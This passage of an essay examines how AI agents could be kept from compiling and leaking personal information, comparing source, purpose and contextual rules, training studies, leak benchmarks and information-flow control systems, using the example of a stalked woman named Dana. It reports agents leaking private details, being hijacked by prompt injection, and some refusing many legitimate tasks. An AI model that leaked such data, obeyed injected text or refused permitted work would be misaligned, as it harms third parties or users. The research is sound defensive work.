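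Fraud investigators would have a similar complaint, because checking whether an anonymous reviewer is a real customer means linking two records. The experiment by Ko and colleagues gives some idea of how much the privacy instruction could hinder them. It lowered Claude 4.5's success rate from 98% to 82% when the request was to find anyone in both tables, and from 99% to 45% when it was to find a particular customer. GPT-5's rate fell by only five or six points on the same requests. The instruction also reduced performance on ordinary analysis by five to ten points, depending on the model, although those users weren't trying to identify anyone.

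The tenant's case is perhaps the most sympathetic. A landlord may own buildings through several companies and evict people under each name. No single court record shows the pattern, so a useful answer has to combine several.

Limiting agents would bring back some of the work that investigating people used to take, and that work was never an equal obstacle for everyone. A newspaper can pay for 30 hours of research if the story is good enough, but a tenant can't, and an obsessed former partner with free evenings may not care how long it takes. Practical obscurity has always been better at stopping someone from profiling thousands of strangers than from finding one particular person.

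It is also hard to say where compilation begins. If an agent capped the number of facts, a user could ask for three this morning and three more after lunch. Justice Kagan raised the same objection to a grace period for location data. A more promising rule would separate the parts of a person's life. An agent could compile facts about someone as a landlord, including evictions, unsafe buildings and the companies involved, but it could not add the landlord's illness or running route. This rule borrows from contextual integrity and would serve the tenant well. A shop could probably still compare its own sales and review records. But the rule suits journalism badly, because investigations often connect parts of people's lives that they would rather keep separate. The reporters who asked about Medico were interested in a family business, organized crime and a corrupt congressman. An exception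 for the press would help them, but the agent would then have to decide who is a journalist and what the investigation is for.

For Dana, this kind of limit would stop the agent from connecting the forum post to her name, or her Saturday runs to her address. It wouldn't keep her address from her former partner, because the address is a single entry in one register, and he could go to her home without knowing anything else about her.

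## Which rule can be trained into a model

A limit on compilation protects Dana only if the model running the agent follows it. Developers can write such a rule into the agent's instructions, but they also rely on training, in which they show the model examples of good answers, or score its own answers and adjust it to produce more of the high-scoring ones. Some rules are much easier to teach through training than others.

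### What training needs

Training needs examples with agreed answers. If half the people labeling the examples would send Dana's phone number to forty classmates and half would not, the model learns the opinion of whoever labeled that case. The model must also be able to observe the inputs it is supposed to respond to. And what it learns has to carry over to new cases, because no training set contains every register and forum that an agent will visit.

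To train a model on a source rule, a developer can label thousands of examples automatically, because the agent can usually see which tool returned a fact and which page it came from. Whether people agree on how the rule applies depends on its wording. They will rarely argue about whether a page opens without a password, but the courts of Alberta and British Columbia disagreed about whether the same kind of photograph was "publicly available". The rule also carries over easily to websites the model has never seen, but it works less well for a note in the agent's own memory that doesn't record where the fact came from.

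A purpose rule has a problem with inputs. The reunion organizer and the former partner can type the same sentence, so an accurate training set would contain identical requests with different right answers. Suppose a fraction q of the people who send that sentence are dangerous. The model has to treat them all alike, and the most it can learn is which treatment does less harm on average. If helping a dangerous person costs H and refusing an honest one costs R, refusing is better when

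q × H > (1 − q) × R

If one requester in a hundred is dangerous, the model should refuse when helping that person would be more than 99 times as bad as turning away an honest user. That may be a sensible policy for home addresses, but the answer then depends on the type of request and not on the user's actual purpose. The model can learn more when honest requests look different from dangerous ones, for example because the user attaches genuine court papers.

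Judging the whole flow of information requires the most inputs. An agent can usually see who will receive a message and what is in it, but often not how the people are related or whether Dana asked her friends not to share her number.

### How often people agree

*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) asked 599 people to compare pairs of messages that AI agents had written for a user. The annotators marked whether each message leaked sensitive information, whether it omitted something the task needed, and which message they preferred. Two annotators agreed about leaks 78.4% of the time.

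Two people answering a yes-or-no question will often agree by luck, so researchers also report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. It was 0.558 for leaks, which is usually called moderate, and 0.606 for preferences. For omissions it was 0.120, although annotators agreed 75.8% of the time. They marked 16.5% of messages as omitting something, and two people marking messages at random at that rate would agree about 72% of the time.

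The figure for leaks probably overstates agreement on harder cases. Tamber and colleagues kept a pair only if all three AI judges found a leak in at least one of its messages. They also removed annotators who gave poor explanations, and let the rest revise their answers after seeing an AI-written summary of each message.

Agreement is higher when somebody has already decided what the agent may share. In *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026), two annotators checked messages against a fixed list of items to include and withhold, and their verdicts matched the automatic scorer's with a kappa of 0.89. Tamber and colleagues' annotators had to decide for themselves what belonged on such a list. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that most disagreement is about what the norm should be, and that people can usually tell whether an agent broke it once it is set.

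Benchmark designers often deal with disagreement by dropping the contested cases. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to label which facts about an invented person were suitable for a given task. GPT-5 played three roles, from someone who guards their privacy closely to someone who hardly worries about it, and a label counted only if all three agreed. Each person had about 147 recorded facts. For an average task, the roles agreed that about 7 were necessary and 84 were inappropriate. The other 56 or so, nearly two in five, had no agreed label and were excluded.

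Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to build AgentCIScope, a test of agents that work across email, documents and other applications. A human annotator checked 50 tasks and agreed with 94.3% of the "protected" labels and 99.4% of the "public" ones. In some of the disputed cases, the annotator thought that hotel staff could reasonably know a guest's preferences, or that a scholarship committee might need an applicant's detailed academic record.

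None of these studies had people apply a source rule or a purpose rule by itself, so a developer can't learn from them which rule would produce more consistent labels.

### What developers ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to decline requests for private or sensitive information about people "even if the information is available somewhere online". This rejects the loose source rule. OpenAI adds that what counts as private depends partly on context. For example, a model may give out a public official's office phone number but not their personal one.

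The phone example depends on the type of information and the person's public role, and again not on the user's purpose. A model can often observe the type and the role, so the rule is fairly easy to train, but it is also blunt. If Dana's home address counts as private, the model should withhold it from all three users, including the person who needs to deliver court papers.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, includes privacy and freedom from undue surveillance in a long list of values that Claude should weigh when deciding whether to help. Anthropic generally prefers cultivating judgment to imposing strict rules, though it accepts that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to spot and are harder to manipulate. Its short list of absolute prohibitions doesn't include ordinary privacy violations.

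Anthropic worries that a model trained to follow a narrow rule even where the rule serves no purpose may draw a broader lesson about its own character. Its example is a rule to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, which might teach the model to care more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. A model trained to use personal information freely whenever it appears on a public web page might similarly learn that the people on those pages don't matter. That is a guess about how training generalizes, and an experiment could test it.

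### Training a model to reason about a flow

*Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Lan, Inan and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-documented attempt to train contextual integrity into a model. The details below come from Lan's doctoral dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), which includes the work.

The researchers first prompted the model to describe the task and its setting, then decide whether sharing each personal detail was necessary, helpful, optional or inappropriate before writing its answer. They went on to train models to do this better, using examples that GPT-4 had written.

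The researchers built the examples in three stages. First, they combined a situation, such as writing an email, with one of ten areas of life, such as healthcare or family, and one of three principles: confidentiality, proportionality or consent. GPT-4 then expanded these combinations into 795 short scenarios, each with a sender, a recipient and a data subject. For each scenario, it listed the types of information that the task required and the types that the principle restricted. For example, a party booking might require a name and the number of guests, while the principle restricted sharing the customer's medical history. Finally, GPT-4 invented specific values for both types and mixed them in a realistic request, using neutral names so that the wording didn't reveal which details were restricted. This produced 729 examples.

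A program calculated the reward by searching the model's final answer for keywords, adding credit for required ones and subtracting it for restricted ones. It also checked that the model had written out its reasoning in the right format. The content of the reasoning did not directly affect the reward, so the model improved its score by changing what it disclosed.

To turn scores into training, the researchers used a method called GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to the same request, and the method compares each answer's reward rᵢ with the rest of the group:

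Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of rewards

If four answers score 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the best gets an advantage of about 1.4, the worst gets about −1.4 and the middle two get 0. Training then makes the best answer more likely and the worst less likely. Two further terms keep each update small and stop the model from moving too far from its original version.

The harder test was whether the training carried over to PrivacyLens, a separate human-annotated benchmark in which an assistant acts on a user's behalf. Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* reports the results for four models. Each cell gives the share of cases with a leak, followed by a helpfulness score out of 3.

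| Model | Original | With the reasoning prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.9%, 1.78 | 28.8%, 1.17 | 31.1%, 1.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.3%, 1.99 | 44.8%, 2.13 | 33.7%, 2.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2%, 1.05 | 21.3%, 1.29 | 18.5%, 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 52.9%, 2.37 | 42.8%, 2.27 | 33.9%, 2.30 |

Training on 729 synthetic examples cut leaks by about a third in three of the models, with little change in helpfulness, which is a good result for so few examples. Both Qwen models leaked much less after training than with the prompt alone, so Microsoft understates the effect when it describes training as reducing leaks nearly as much as the prompt did. Llama didn't improve. It had leaked the least before training, but it was also the least helpful, so it may have been sharing less of everything.

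The models learned something narrower than Nissenbaum's theory. GPT-4 determined which details each task required, so the models were trained on GPT-4's version of the norms. The reward does not depend on where a fact came from, and the model accepts the stated task as true. The result is close to a purpose rule when users are honest about the task. Lan acknowledges that social norms vary and change, and argues that even partial adherence to them makes agents more trustworthy.

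Matching keywords is also a crude way to detect a leak. If the restricted keyword is "diabetes", a message that mentions daily insulin injections could reveal the illness without losing any points. Tamber and colleagues criticize this kind of reward and replace it with an AI judge. For each new answer it scores, they give the judge two earlier answers to the same request, along with people's verdicts on them and the reasons for those verdicts. Small open models trained this way improved substantially on several privacy benchmarks, but people have to annotate every training request.

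*It Takes Two* (2026) tested how well Lan and colleagues' method holds up as an agent's memory fills. It used CIMemories, a benchmark in which sharing a fact may be appropriate for one task but not for another. After 48 tasks, the untrained model had wrongly revealed about 26% of the facts that some tasks required it to withhold. Lan and colleagues' method reduced this only to about 21%, while the paper's own method, SELFCI, kept it below 5%. SELFCI's developers ran the comparison and used one small model. Still, the result shows that progress on one privacy benchmark may not carry over to another.

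Later training can also undo a rule the model has learned. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) found that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful can make it worse at judging which memories a task needs. One model brought up an inheritance dispute in a visa application. Developers would therefore have to retest privacy after each round of training, even training unrelated to privacy.

### How current agents behave

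No published benchmark measures how often agents leak personal information in everyday use. Researchers choose difficult cases for benchmarks, so the results are better for comparing agents than for estimating a person's risk.

CIMemories is useful for measuring consistency. Mireshghallah and colleagues gave models the memories of ten invented people and asked them to write messages to recipients such as landlords and loan officers. They counted a fact as leaked if the model ever revealed it in a task where sharing it was inappropriate. GPT-5's leak rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. When the researchers ran each prompt five times, the rate reached 25.1%, because the model leaked different facts on different runs.

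With stricter privacy instructions, GPT-5 committed fewer violations but also left out more of what the recipient needed. The models could usually identify the relevant area of a person's life but had trouble choosing which details within it to share. GPT-5 gave a financial aid office 81.7% of the necessary financial facts, but also 14.3% of those it should have withheld. Models sometimes shared facts from unrelated areas too. In one lease negotiation, a model told the landlord about the user's suspended nursing license.

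Those models date from 2025. In June 2026, Goel and Gurevych tested fifteen newer models on 117 tasks in a simulated workspace with a calendar, messages, shopping lists and other personal data. The tasks checked whether agents would include items next to the one requested, share too much when the request was vague, or send something to the wrong kind of recipient. Twelve of the fifteen models leaked information in more than half the tasks.

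An agent can be fairly useful without leaking constantly. Claude Opus 4.7 included everything required in 81.2% of tasks and leaked in 13.7%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro included everything required in 96.6% but leaked in 98.3%. But a low leak rate may only mean that an agent refuses a lot. Another model leaked in 18.8% of tasks and refused 41.9%.

AgentCIScope, from October 2026, tested more recent models on 936 tasks. Guo and colleagues ran twelve combinations of a model and a framework, the software that connects the model to its tools. The table shows seven of these combinations.

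| Model and framework | Completed the task | Leaked on the first run | Leaked in at least one of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenClaw | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenClaw | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI Agents SDK | 96.9% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google ADK | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3, OpenClaw | 98.2% | 88.4% | 97.4% |
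| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google ADK | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

The researchers kept only tasks on which another agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol, had already leaked information, so high leak rates were likely. But nobody asked the agents to disclose anything improper. In one task, a recruiting coordinator wanted to update a hiring manager on the candidates and asked the agent to use the source's wording where it mattered. GPT-6 Astra included a note about one applicant's criminal record, which the manager had no authority to see.

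The repeated runs are encouraging because the leaks were concentrated in particular tasks, which developers can study and train on. If Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code had an independent 32.5% chance of leaking on every run of every task, it would have leaked at least once in about 86% of tasks after five runs. It did so in only 46%. But the same model leaked 11 percentage points more often in OpenClaw than in Claude Code, so training the model won't be enough.

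Agents were also much better at protecting some types of information than others. On average they leaked 17.1% of protected credit card details and 29.4% of Social Security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. This suggests that models have learned to recognize data that looks sensitive better than they have learned to judge which flows are appropriate. Dana's Saturday running route looks more like a preference than a credit card number, so an agent that relies on how sensitive data looks might readily pass it on.

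### Knowing the answer and acting on it

A model may judge a flow of information correctly when asked about it and still send the message. *MPCI-Bench* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested both judgment and action with pairs of scenarios based on the same photograph, one where sharing it was appropriate and one where it wasn't. GPT-4o was right 88.5% of the time when asked whether the agent should share. Its other scores imply that it wrongly approved about one in ten of the inappropriate cases. But when it had to complete the task, it leaked the sensitive image in 90.4% of the inappropriate cases and sensitive text in 43.7%.

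GPT-4o is an old model, and GPT-5 behaved better in the same test. The gap between a model's answers and its behavior still matters for choosing a rule, because a developer who only quizzed a model on the rule could conclude that training had succeeded. Even a realistic written test may be too easy. Microsoft rebuilt PrivacyLens so that agents used live tools. In tasks with two tools, the leak rate of OpenAI's o3 under a general instruction to respect privacy rose from 17.4% to 24.3%.

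A model can also reach correct verdicts with poor understanding. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested eight older open models on information that concerns several people, such as group photos and contact lists. Most recognized that the information belonged to more than one person. Their accuracy in judging whether sharing it was appropriate ranged from about 60% to 96%. But the right answer was always no, so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100%.

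The largest Qwen model got at least 91% of those verdicts right, but it correctly identified the other people affected in fewer than two-thirds of cases. In a case like Dana's, that model might refuse for the right reason or just because the request involves personal data. A developer could find out which only by also testing it on cases where sharing is appropriate.

An agent's behavior can also depend on what the agents around it do. *Got a Secret?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa, 2026) simulated a social network of 2,533 agents, each of which knew private details about an invented user. Over 25 simulated days, 12.8% of the replies that followed a reply leaking private details also leaked them, compared with 1.6% of the replies that followed one with no leak.

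That eightfold difference doesn't prove that the agents copied each other, because some discussions invite personal details more than others. Leaks were far more common in a forum for introductions than in one about software tools. In a separate experiment, Priyanshu and colleagues put one agent at a time into a frozen copy of the network, with planted posts that encouraged disclosure in some versions. Telling the agent to keep private information to itself reduced the number of leaking posts from 2,296 to 482 for GPT-5, but only from 2,624 to 2,102 for GPT-4o.

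If agents do pick up norms from each other, training based on contextual integrity is especially vulnerable, because a model that has learned to look for the customs of its setting may take widespread oversharing as evidence that oversharing is normal. A source rule doesn't have this weakness, because a user's medical record still comes from a private file even if many other agents are posting their users' records.

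### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies compares training a model on a source rule with training the same model on a purpose rule. Lan and colleagues compare training with prompting, and Tamber and colleagues compare ways of using human judgments. Each study starts with a fixed idea of appropriate sharing.

In a fair comparison, researchers would train one copy of a model on a source rule, another on a purpose rule and a third on norms for whole information flows. A control copy would get the same amount of training on unrelated tasks. The researchers would have to write out each rule in full before seeing the test cases.

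All the copies should train on the same scenarios, with answers that follow each copy's rule. Four sources, four purposes, three kinds of recipient and five types of information give 240 combinations. With three wordings of each, that makes 720 examples, about as many as Lan and colleagues used. The researchers would leave some sources and purposes out of training. A model trained without any examples of a pseudonymous forum or a debt collector would then have to apply its rule to one.

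The test should also vary the information the model is given. In one version, every fact would carry a label stating its origin, and the user would state a true purpose. In others, the label or the purpose would be missing. If the source rule did well only with labels, it would depend on software to supply them. Each model would need to both answer questions about the cases and carry out the tasks with real tools, repeating each one several times.

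The researchers would need two scores. One would measure how often a model followed its own rule, and a source rule would probably score well because it leaves less to interpret. But a model can follow a bad rule perfectly, so a model that always gave Dana's address to her former partner might get a perfect score. The other score would measure how often the model did what a panel of people thought it should have done. The panel would need to hear from people in Dana's position as well as from users, and to know the requester's real purpose even when the model lacked that information.

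Disagreement among the panel's members would limit how precisely the two rules could be compared. If the members agreed only 78% of the time, as Tamber and colleagues' annotators did, a gap of two or three points between the rules could depend on who rated which case. The researchers would need several ratings of every case and would have to report the contested cases separately instead of throwing them out.

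## Enforcing the rules in software around the model

Training makes a model more likely to follow a rule, but even the agent that leaked least in AgentCIScope leaked information in about a third of the tasks. Developers can also put the rule into ordinary software between the model and its tools. That software determines which of the model's proposed actions are carried out.

### Labels that stay with the data

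Information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s, enforces rules by attaching labels to data. When a tool reads an email, the software labels the text with who may read it. Anything the model then writes inherits the labels of everything the model has read, because nobody can reliably tell which parts it used. Before the agent sends a message, the software checks the message's label and blocks the message if the label excludes any recipient. In effect, this is a source rule that also covers text derived from the source, so a summary of a medical email keeps the email's restrictions.

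Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe Microsoft's version for agents, FIDES. Its labels have two parts. One is the set of people who may read the data. The other records whether the data is trusted, which guards against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent will read. When the agent combines two items, the result is untrusted if either item is, and only people who may read both may read the result:

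readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose a user asks the agent to check three recent emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The email tool labels the text of the messages it returns as untrusted. If the model read that text, the whole conversation would become untrusted and the agent could no longer change the calendar. FIDES therefore stores the text in variables and shows the model only their names. The model can send a question about a variable to a second, isolated model with no tools, and limit the answer to yes or no. A yes-or-no answer is too short to carry hidden instructions, so a policy can safely accept it. If the answer is yes, the isolated model extracts the details into another variable, and the main model passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it. FIDES checks the labels against the tool's policy before allowing the call.

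Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 planted attacks in simulated workplaces, banks and travel services. With GPT-4o and no label checks, 152 attack attempts succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. The benchmark's scorer counted three against FIDES, but the researchers inspected these and found no real breach. The table shows how many tasks the agents completed without attacks.

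| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding text in variables recovers some of the performance lost to the checks, except in the travel tasks, where GPT-4o handled the variables badly. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, FIDES's travel score rose to 68%. Both models are old, and current ones would probably lose less performance.

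These results are about outsiders hijacking an agent, which is a different problem from an agent misjudging what to share. FIDES assumes that the user is trustworthy and by default doesn't check what the agent tells the user, who in Dana's case is the former partner. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, built a successor, Prudentia, whose policy allows a message if its recipients may read the data or if the agent decided to send it without having seen untrusted text. The policy could therefore let an agent overshare through its own poor judgment. To prevent that, a developer has to require the recipient check for every message.

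CaMeL, another 2025 design, restricts plans more tightly than FIDES. According to *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), one model turns the user's request into a complete program before any tool has run, and a second model reads untrusted text but can't alter the program. A FIDES agent can open a variable partway through a task and accept the resulting restrictions, whereas a CaMeL plan can't depend on what the tools return. CaMeL also records where each value came from and who may receive it, and gives each tool its own policy. Developers can therefore write more specific rules, such as letting a tool accept a bank account number only from a trusted source, but the protection depends on how well they write each tool's policy.

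Girrens and Wang's own system, SPA, extends labels to an agent's memory. It stores each result with its label and restores the label when a later task retrieves the result, so a restriction on Dana's phone number would still apply months later. Turning on the label checks cut SPA's task completion on AgentDojo from 53% to 29%, mainly because many legitimate tasks require an agent to act on outside information.

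### A public fact in a blocked message

Suppose the user rents a flat from Dana and wants to move. A prospective landlord asks for proof that Dana owns the current flat. In one session, the agent reads and answers an email from the user's clinic, then looks up Dana's entry in the property register and writes to the prospective landlord. The register entry is public, but only the user and the clinic may read the email.

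readers(email) = {user, clinic}

readers(register entry) = everyone

readers(message) = {user, clinic} ∩ everyone = {user, clinic}

The landlord isn't in that set, so the software blocks the message, even if it contains only the register entry. The software records that the model read the medical email but can't detect whether the model used it when writing to the landlord. Keeping the email in a variable would avoid the problem if an isolated model could draft the reply to the clinic. It wouldn't help if the agent's next step depended on what the email said.

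This is over-labeling, also called label creep or label explosion. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers, warns that it can end with every item carrying every label, which makes the labels useless.

The same arithmetic makes information-flow control too permissive about profiles. It carries existing restrictions forward but never adds new ones, so a profile built entirely from public facts is treated as public.

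### Attempts to reduce over-labeling

A developer could divide the work so that the agent that reads the medical email isn't the one that writes to the landlord. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated arrangements like this and counted how many tool calls introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. Giving the sensitive tools to particular agents helped, and so did adding agents, although the number of connections to monitor could grow with the square of the number of agents. But labels kept spreading even when each agent could communicate directly only with the agents it needed. The simulation involved no language model, so it can't show how real agents would divide their work. The paper's conclusion that systems also need a way to remove labels seems sound, because the spread follows from the rule for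 combining labels.

In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) try to work out which of its inputs a model used. Their tool examines the model's attention, the mechanism it uses to draw on earlier text, and drops the labels of inputs that don't seem to have affected the output. Developers can set a limit on how often the tool may miss a real influence. With the limit at 1%, it removed between 44% and 66% of the unnecessary labels in calls from open-source programs, depending on the model, and about half in a test with an agent. It might well let the landlord's message through. However, information-flow control is appealing because it makes no exceptions, and losing the label on one real flow in a hundred gives up some of that appeal. The 1% is also an average, and it holds only if new cases resemble the ones used to calibrate the tool.

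*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) keeps the labels strict and gives the agent ways to recover from a block. The agent can read the medical email in a temporary branch of the conversation, which returns only an answer in a fixed format and then disappears. The main conversation never takes on the email's label, so the agent can still write to the landlord. If that doesn't work, a person or another approved authority can authorize one exact message without relaxing any other restriction. APPA's usefulness scores ranged from 64% to 91% across its tests, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 protected runs. APPA also checks the permissions of the agent's own user, as it does for any other recipient, and this matters more for Dana than the scores do.

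Prudentia tells the agent about the labels so that it can plan around them, which cut human approvals by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES. For example, the user can vouch once for an email containing ten errands instead of approving each errand. Kolluri and colleagues considered similarly letting the user lift a restriction on who may read private data, but left this option out. They thought that releasing private information depends so much on the situation that a person should judge each action separately. A label can show that the landlord isn't permitted to read the information, but not whether the landlord has a good reason to see it.

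### Checking the purpose

Databases can enforce a declared purpose. In the purpose-based access control that Byun, Bertino and Li proposed in 2005, each item of data is labeled with the purposes it may and may not be used for. The purposes form a tree, so permission for marketing also covers narrower purposes such as marketing by email. Users state a purpose with each query. The database checks that their role allows them to claim it, then returns only data that may be used for that purpose. This stops a billing clerk from claiming to be treating a patient, but a doctor could still falsely claim treatment as the purpose when looking up a neighbor.

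Genomics uses the Data Use Ontology for the same job. It provides standard codes for the conditions attached to people's genetic data, such as use only in research on a particular disease. If a researcher's application uses the same codes, software can compare the two and produce a recommendation for the committee that decides on access. Both systems rely on a limited list of purposes and on applicants who are accountable to an institution. Users of a personal agent can ask for anything, and Dana's former partner isn't accountable to any institution.

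*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) avoids the fixed list by deriving the limits from each request. A model or a set of rules turns the user's message into a short-lived certificate, which states what kinds of action the request justifies, on which records, within what limits and until when. Web pages, attachments and the agent's memory can't add to it. The software hides tools that the certificate doesn't cover and checks every action the agent proposes. If a user asks for a summary of this month's records, the agent can read them but not export them, even if its account has permission for both. A tightly written certificate for fixing a bug in matplotlib would not have covered a search for personal information about Scott Shambaugh.

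The certificate can only take permissions away:

allowed actions = standing permissions ∩ certificate

If the software misreads a request, the agent may get more freedom than the task requires, but never more than its account already had.

Precise certificates are hard to produce. Three open-weight models identified the general kind of action in 73% to 85% of test requests, but the exact records in only 18% to 58%. Zhu and Wang then ran the whole system on invented tasks, including 198 trials with an attack or an ambiguous request. The agents carried out no unsafe actions, but in 40 of those trials the system accepted an unsafe draft for later review, typically because the certificate's limits were missing or too loose.

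None of the 108 harmless trials finished without human review. A third produced a draft for someone to approve, and most of the others failed because the agent filled in a tool's fields incorrectly. These results probably reflect the models, which were well behind the best available, as much as the method. When Zhu and Wang re-scored the same trials with stricter limits, the unsafe drafts disappeared, but the share of harmless trials that produced anything usable fell from 33% to 14%.

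Zhu and Wang use "intent" to mean what the user asked for, since software can't observe what the user privately wants. A certificate therefore keeps an agent to its task but doesn't show whether the user described the task honestly.

### Source as the outer limit

Certificates suggest a way to combine the two kinds of rule. Labels based on source would limit what an agent may ever do with a fact, and purpose or context would narrow that limit in each case. Two systems from October 2026 each develop part of this idea.

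*Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) puts a gate between a model and a store of documents. A person or institution labels each document in advance with its sensitivity and the roles that may receive it. The gate also checks a list of who is responsible for whom, so a doctor can get the chart of a patient she treats but not a stranger's. Like AirGapAgent, an earlier design that gives an agent only the data its task requires, the system relies on keeping information from the model. The gate never reads the request, so no wording of the request can get around it. It also ignores the stated purpose and limits access by role and relationship, which makes the design closer to contextual integrity than to a purpose rule.

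Thornton and colleagues tested the gate on 2,520 decisions, using 24 fictional people and 105 invented documents, mostly medical. With human labels, it followed the policy every time, which was expected because the gate only applies the policy. The researchers then had six models write the labels, one of them in two configurations. Depending on the configuration, the gate allowed between 9 and 64 of the 2,261 requests it should have refused, and refused between 26 and 100 (10% to 39%) of the 259 it should have allowed.

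The models were fairly good at judging sensitivity, matching the human label on 78% to 86% of documents, but their lists of permitted roles matched on only 23% to 80%. The human labels came from a single annotator, and a second person might also have disagreed with some of them. But the models were also inconsistent, and between 13 and 124 of the gate's decisions changed when each model labeled the same documents five times. Thornton and colleagues explain that a document shows what it contains, but someone has to decide who should receive it.

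They did not measure how useful an assistant is behind the gate, but some loss is foreseeable because each label covers a whole document. If a record contains both a diagnosis and a billing code, the billing clerk gets both or neither. The gate controls only what reaches the model, so a doctor's agent could still paste a chart into the wrong email. Labels that travel with the data would cover that case.

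*PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google design that handles context much more flexibly. Before an agent acts, a model plans the task and notes where each piece of information came from, whom it concerns and why it was collected. The system then simulates what each recipient could infer by combining the message with what they already know. In one scenario, a meeting agenda didn't mention a confidential audit, but its list of procedural problems and remedies would have revealed the audit to the manager under review. The system can remove or blur details, block the action or ask the user. It blocks high-risk disclosures about third parties no matter how useful they would be.

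Simulating inferences addresses aggregation, which labels don't address at all. Staab and colleagues tested PrivacyFlow on 986 sequences of office and household tasks. The table shows the share of sequences with no detected privacy violation and the average usefulness score out of 1, before and after adding PrivacyFlow.

| Model | No violation detected | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.9%, then 75.1% | 0.970, then 0.942 |
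| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.8%, then 68.8% | 0.964, then 0.909 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.6%, then 81.7% | 0.846, then 0.759 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38.3%, then 75.3% | 0.922, then 0.766 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0%, then 58.8% | 0.892, then 0.780 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14.6%, then 69.8% | 0.902, then 0.716 |

Telling three of these models to respect privacy had little effect, so the extra reasoning clearly makes a difference. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, however, it made tasks take 3.9 times as long and use 2.9 times as many tokens, the units of text that models process. GPT-5.4 consulted the user on 89% of steps, which hardly anyone would tolerate. The user in these tests was another model, and it approved most of what the agent proposed.

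PrivacyFlow also has no software to enforce its limits. Its planning model lists the information the agent may send, but the agent can still send other information, and the list itself may be wrong. The test counted disclosures to outsiders but not what the agent told its own user. A complete combination of these methods would need Privacy Conductor's fixed gate and labels on whatever passes through it. PrivacyFlow's reasoning would then apply only to what the labels allow.

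The best argument for building a system with both checks is that they tend to fail for different reasons. Labels work the same way however badly the model understands the situation, and a purpose check can stop a permitted reader from getting more than the task requires. Suppose the labels would miss 10% of bad disclosures and the purpose check 20%. If the errors are unrelated, only 2% get past both. But using both checks also increases mistaken refusals. If each blocks 10% of good disclosures, and those errors are also unrelated, together they block 19%.

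The combination works well for Dana's phone number. She emailed it to a few classmates, so a label naming them as its only readers would keep the organizer's agent from sending it to forty people, whatever the purpose. Her address is much harder to protect, because the register's label lets anyone see it and her former partner can invent a purpose. The outer limit protects her only if someone makes it stricter than the register's label. For example, a rule could let an agent give a register address to a postal service or to a professional who delivers court papers, but never show it to a private user.

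### Who writes the policy?

Someone has to write that rule, and thousands like it. A clinic has managers who can decide which roles see which records and answer for the decision, but nobody does this for a personal mailbox with 50,000 messages.

Software can set some of the rules by default. For AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues suggest treating the sender and recipients of an email as its permitted readers. That protects Dana's number, but it stops a user from forwarding a plumber's number to a neighbor. Users can make exceptions, but many will approve them by reflex, and users are the wrong people to decide about Dana's data. Companies could write the rules themselves, but then, as Diamantis worries, they may choose the norms that suit them.

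Having a model translate plain-language rules into enforceable policy doesn't solve the problem yet. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that an instruction such as "do not share sensitive data" depends on what counts as sensitive in each context, and treats reliable translation as an open research problem. Thornton and colleagues propose that a model draft the description of each document and an accountable person approve the list of recipients, but they leave testing this to future work.

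The person with the most at stake could also set the label. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), another design based on information-flow control, lets data subjects register protected records themselves. But Dana would have to register with every agent that might look for her, and she doesn't know which one her former partner uses.

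## What happens when the task is falsely described

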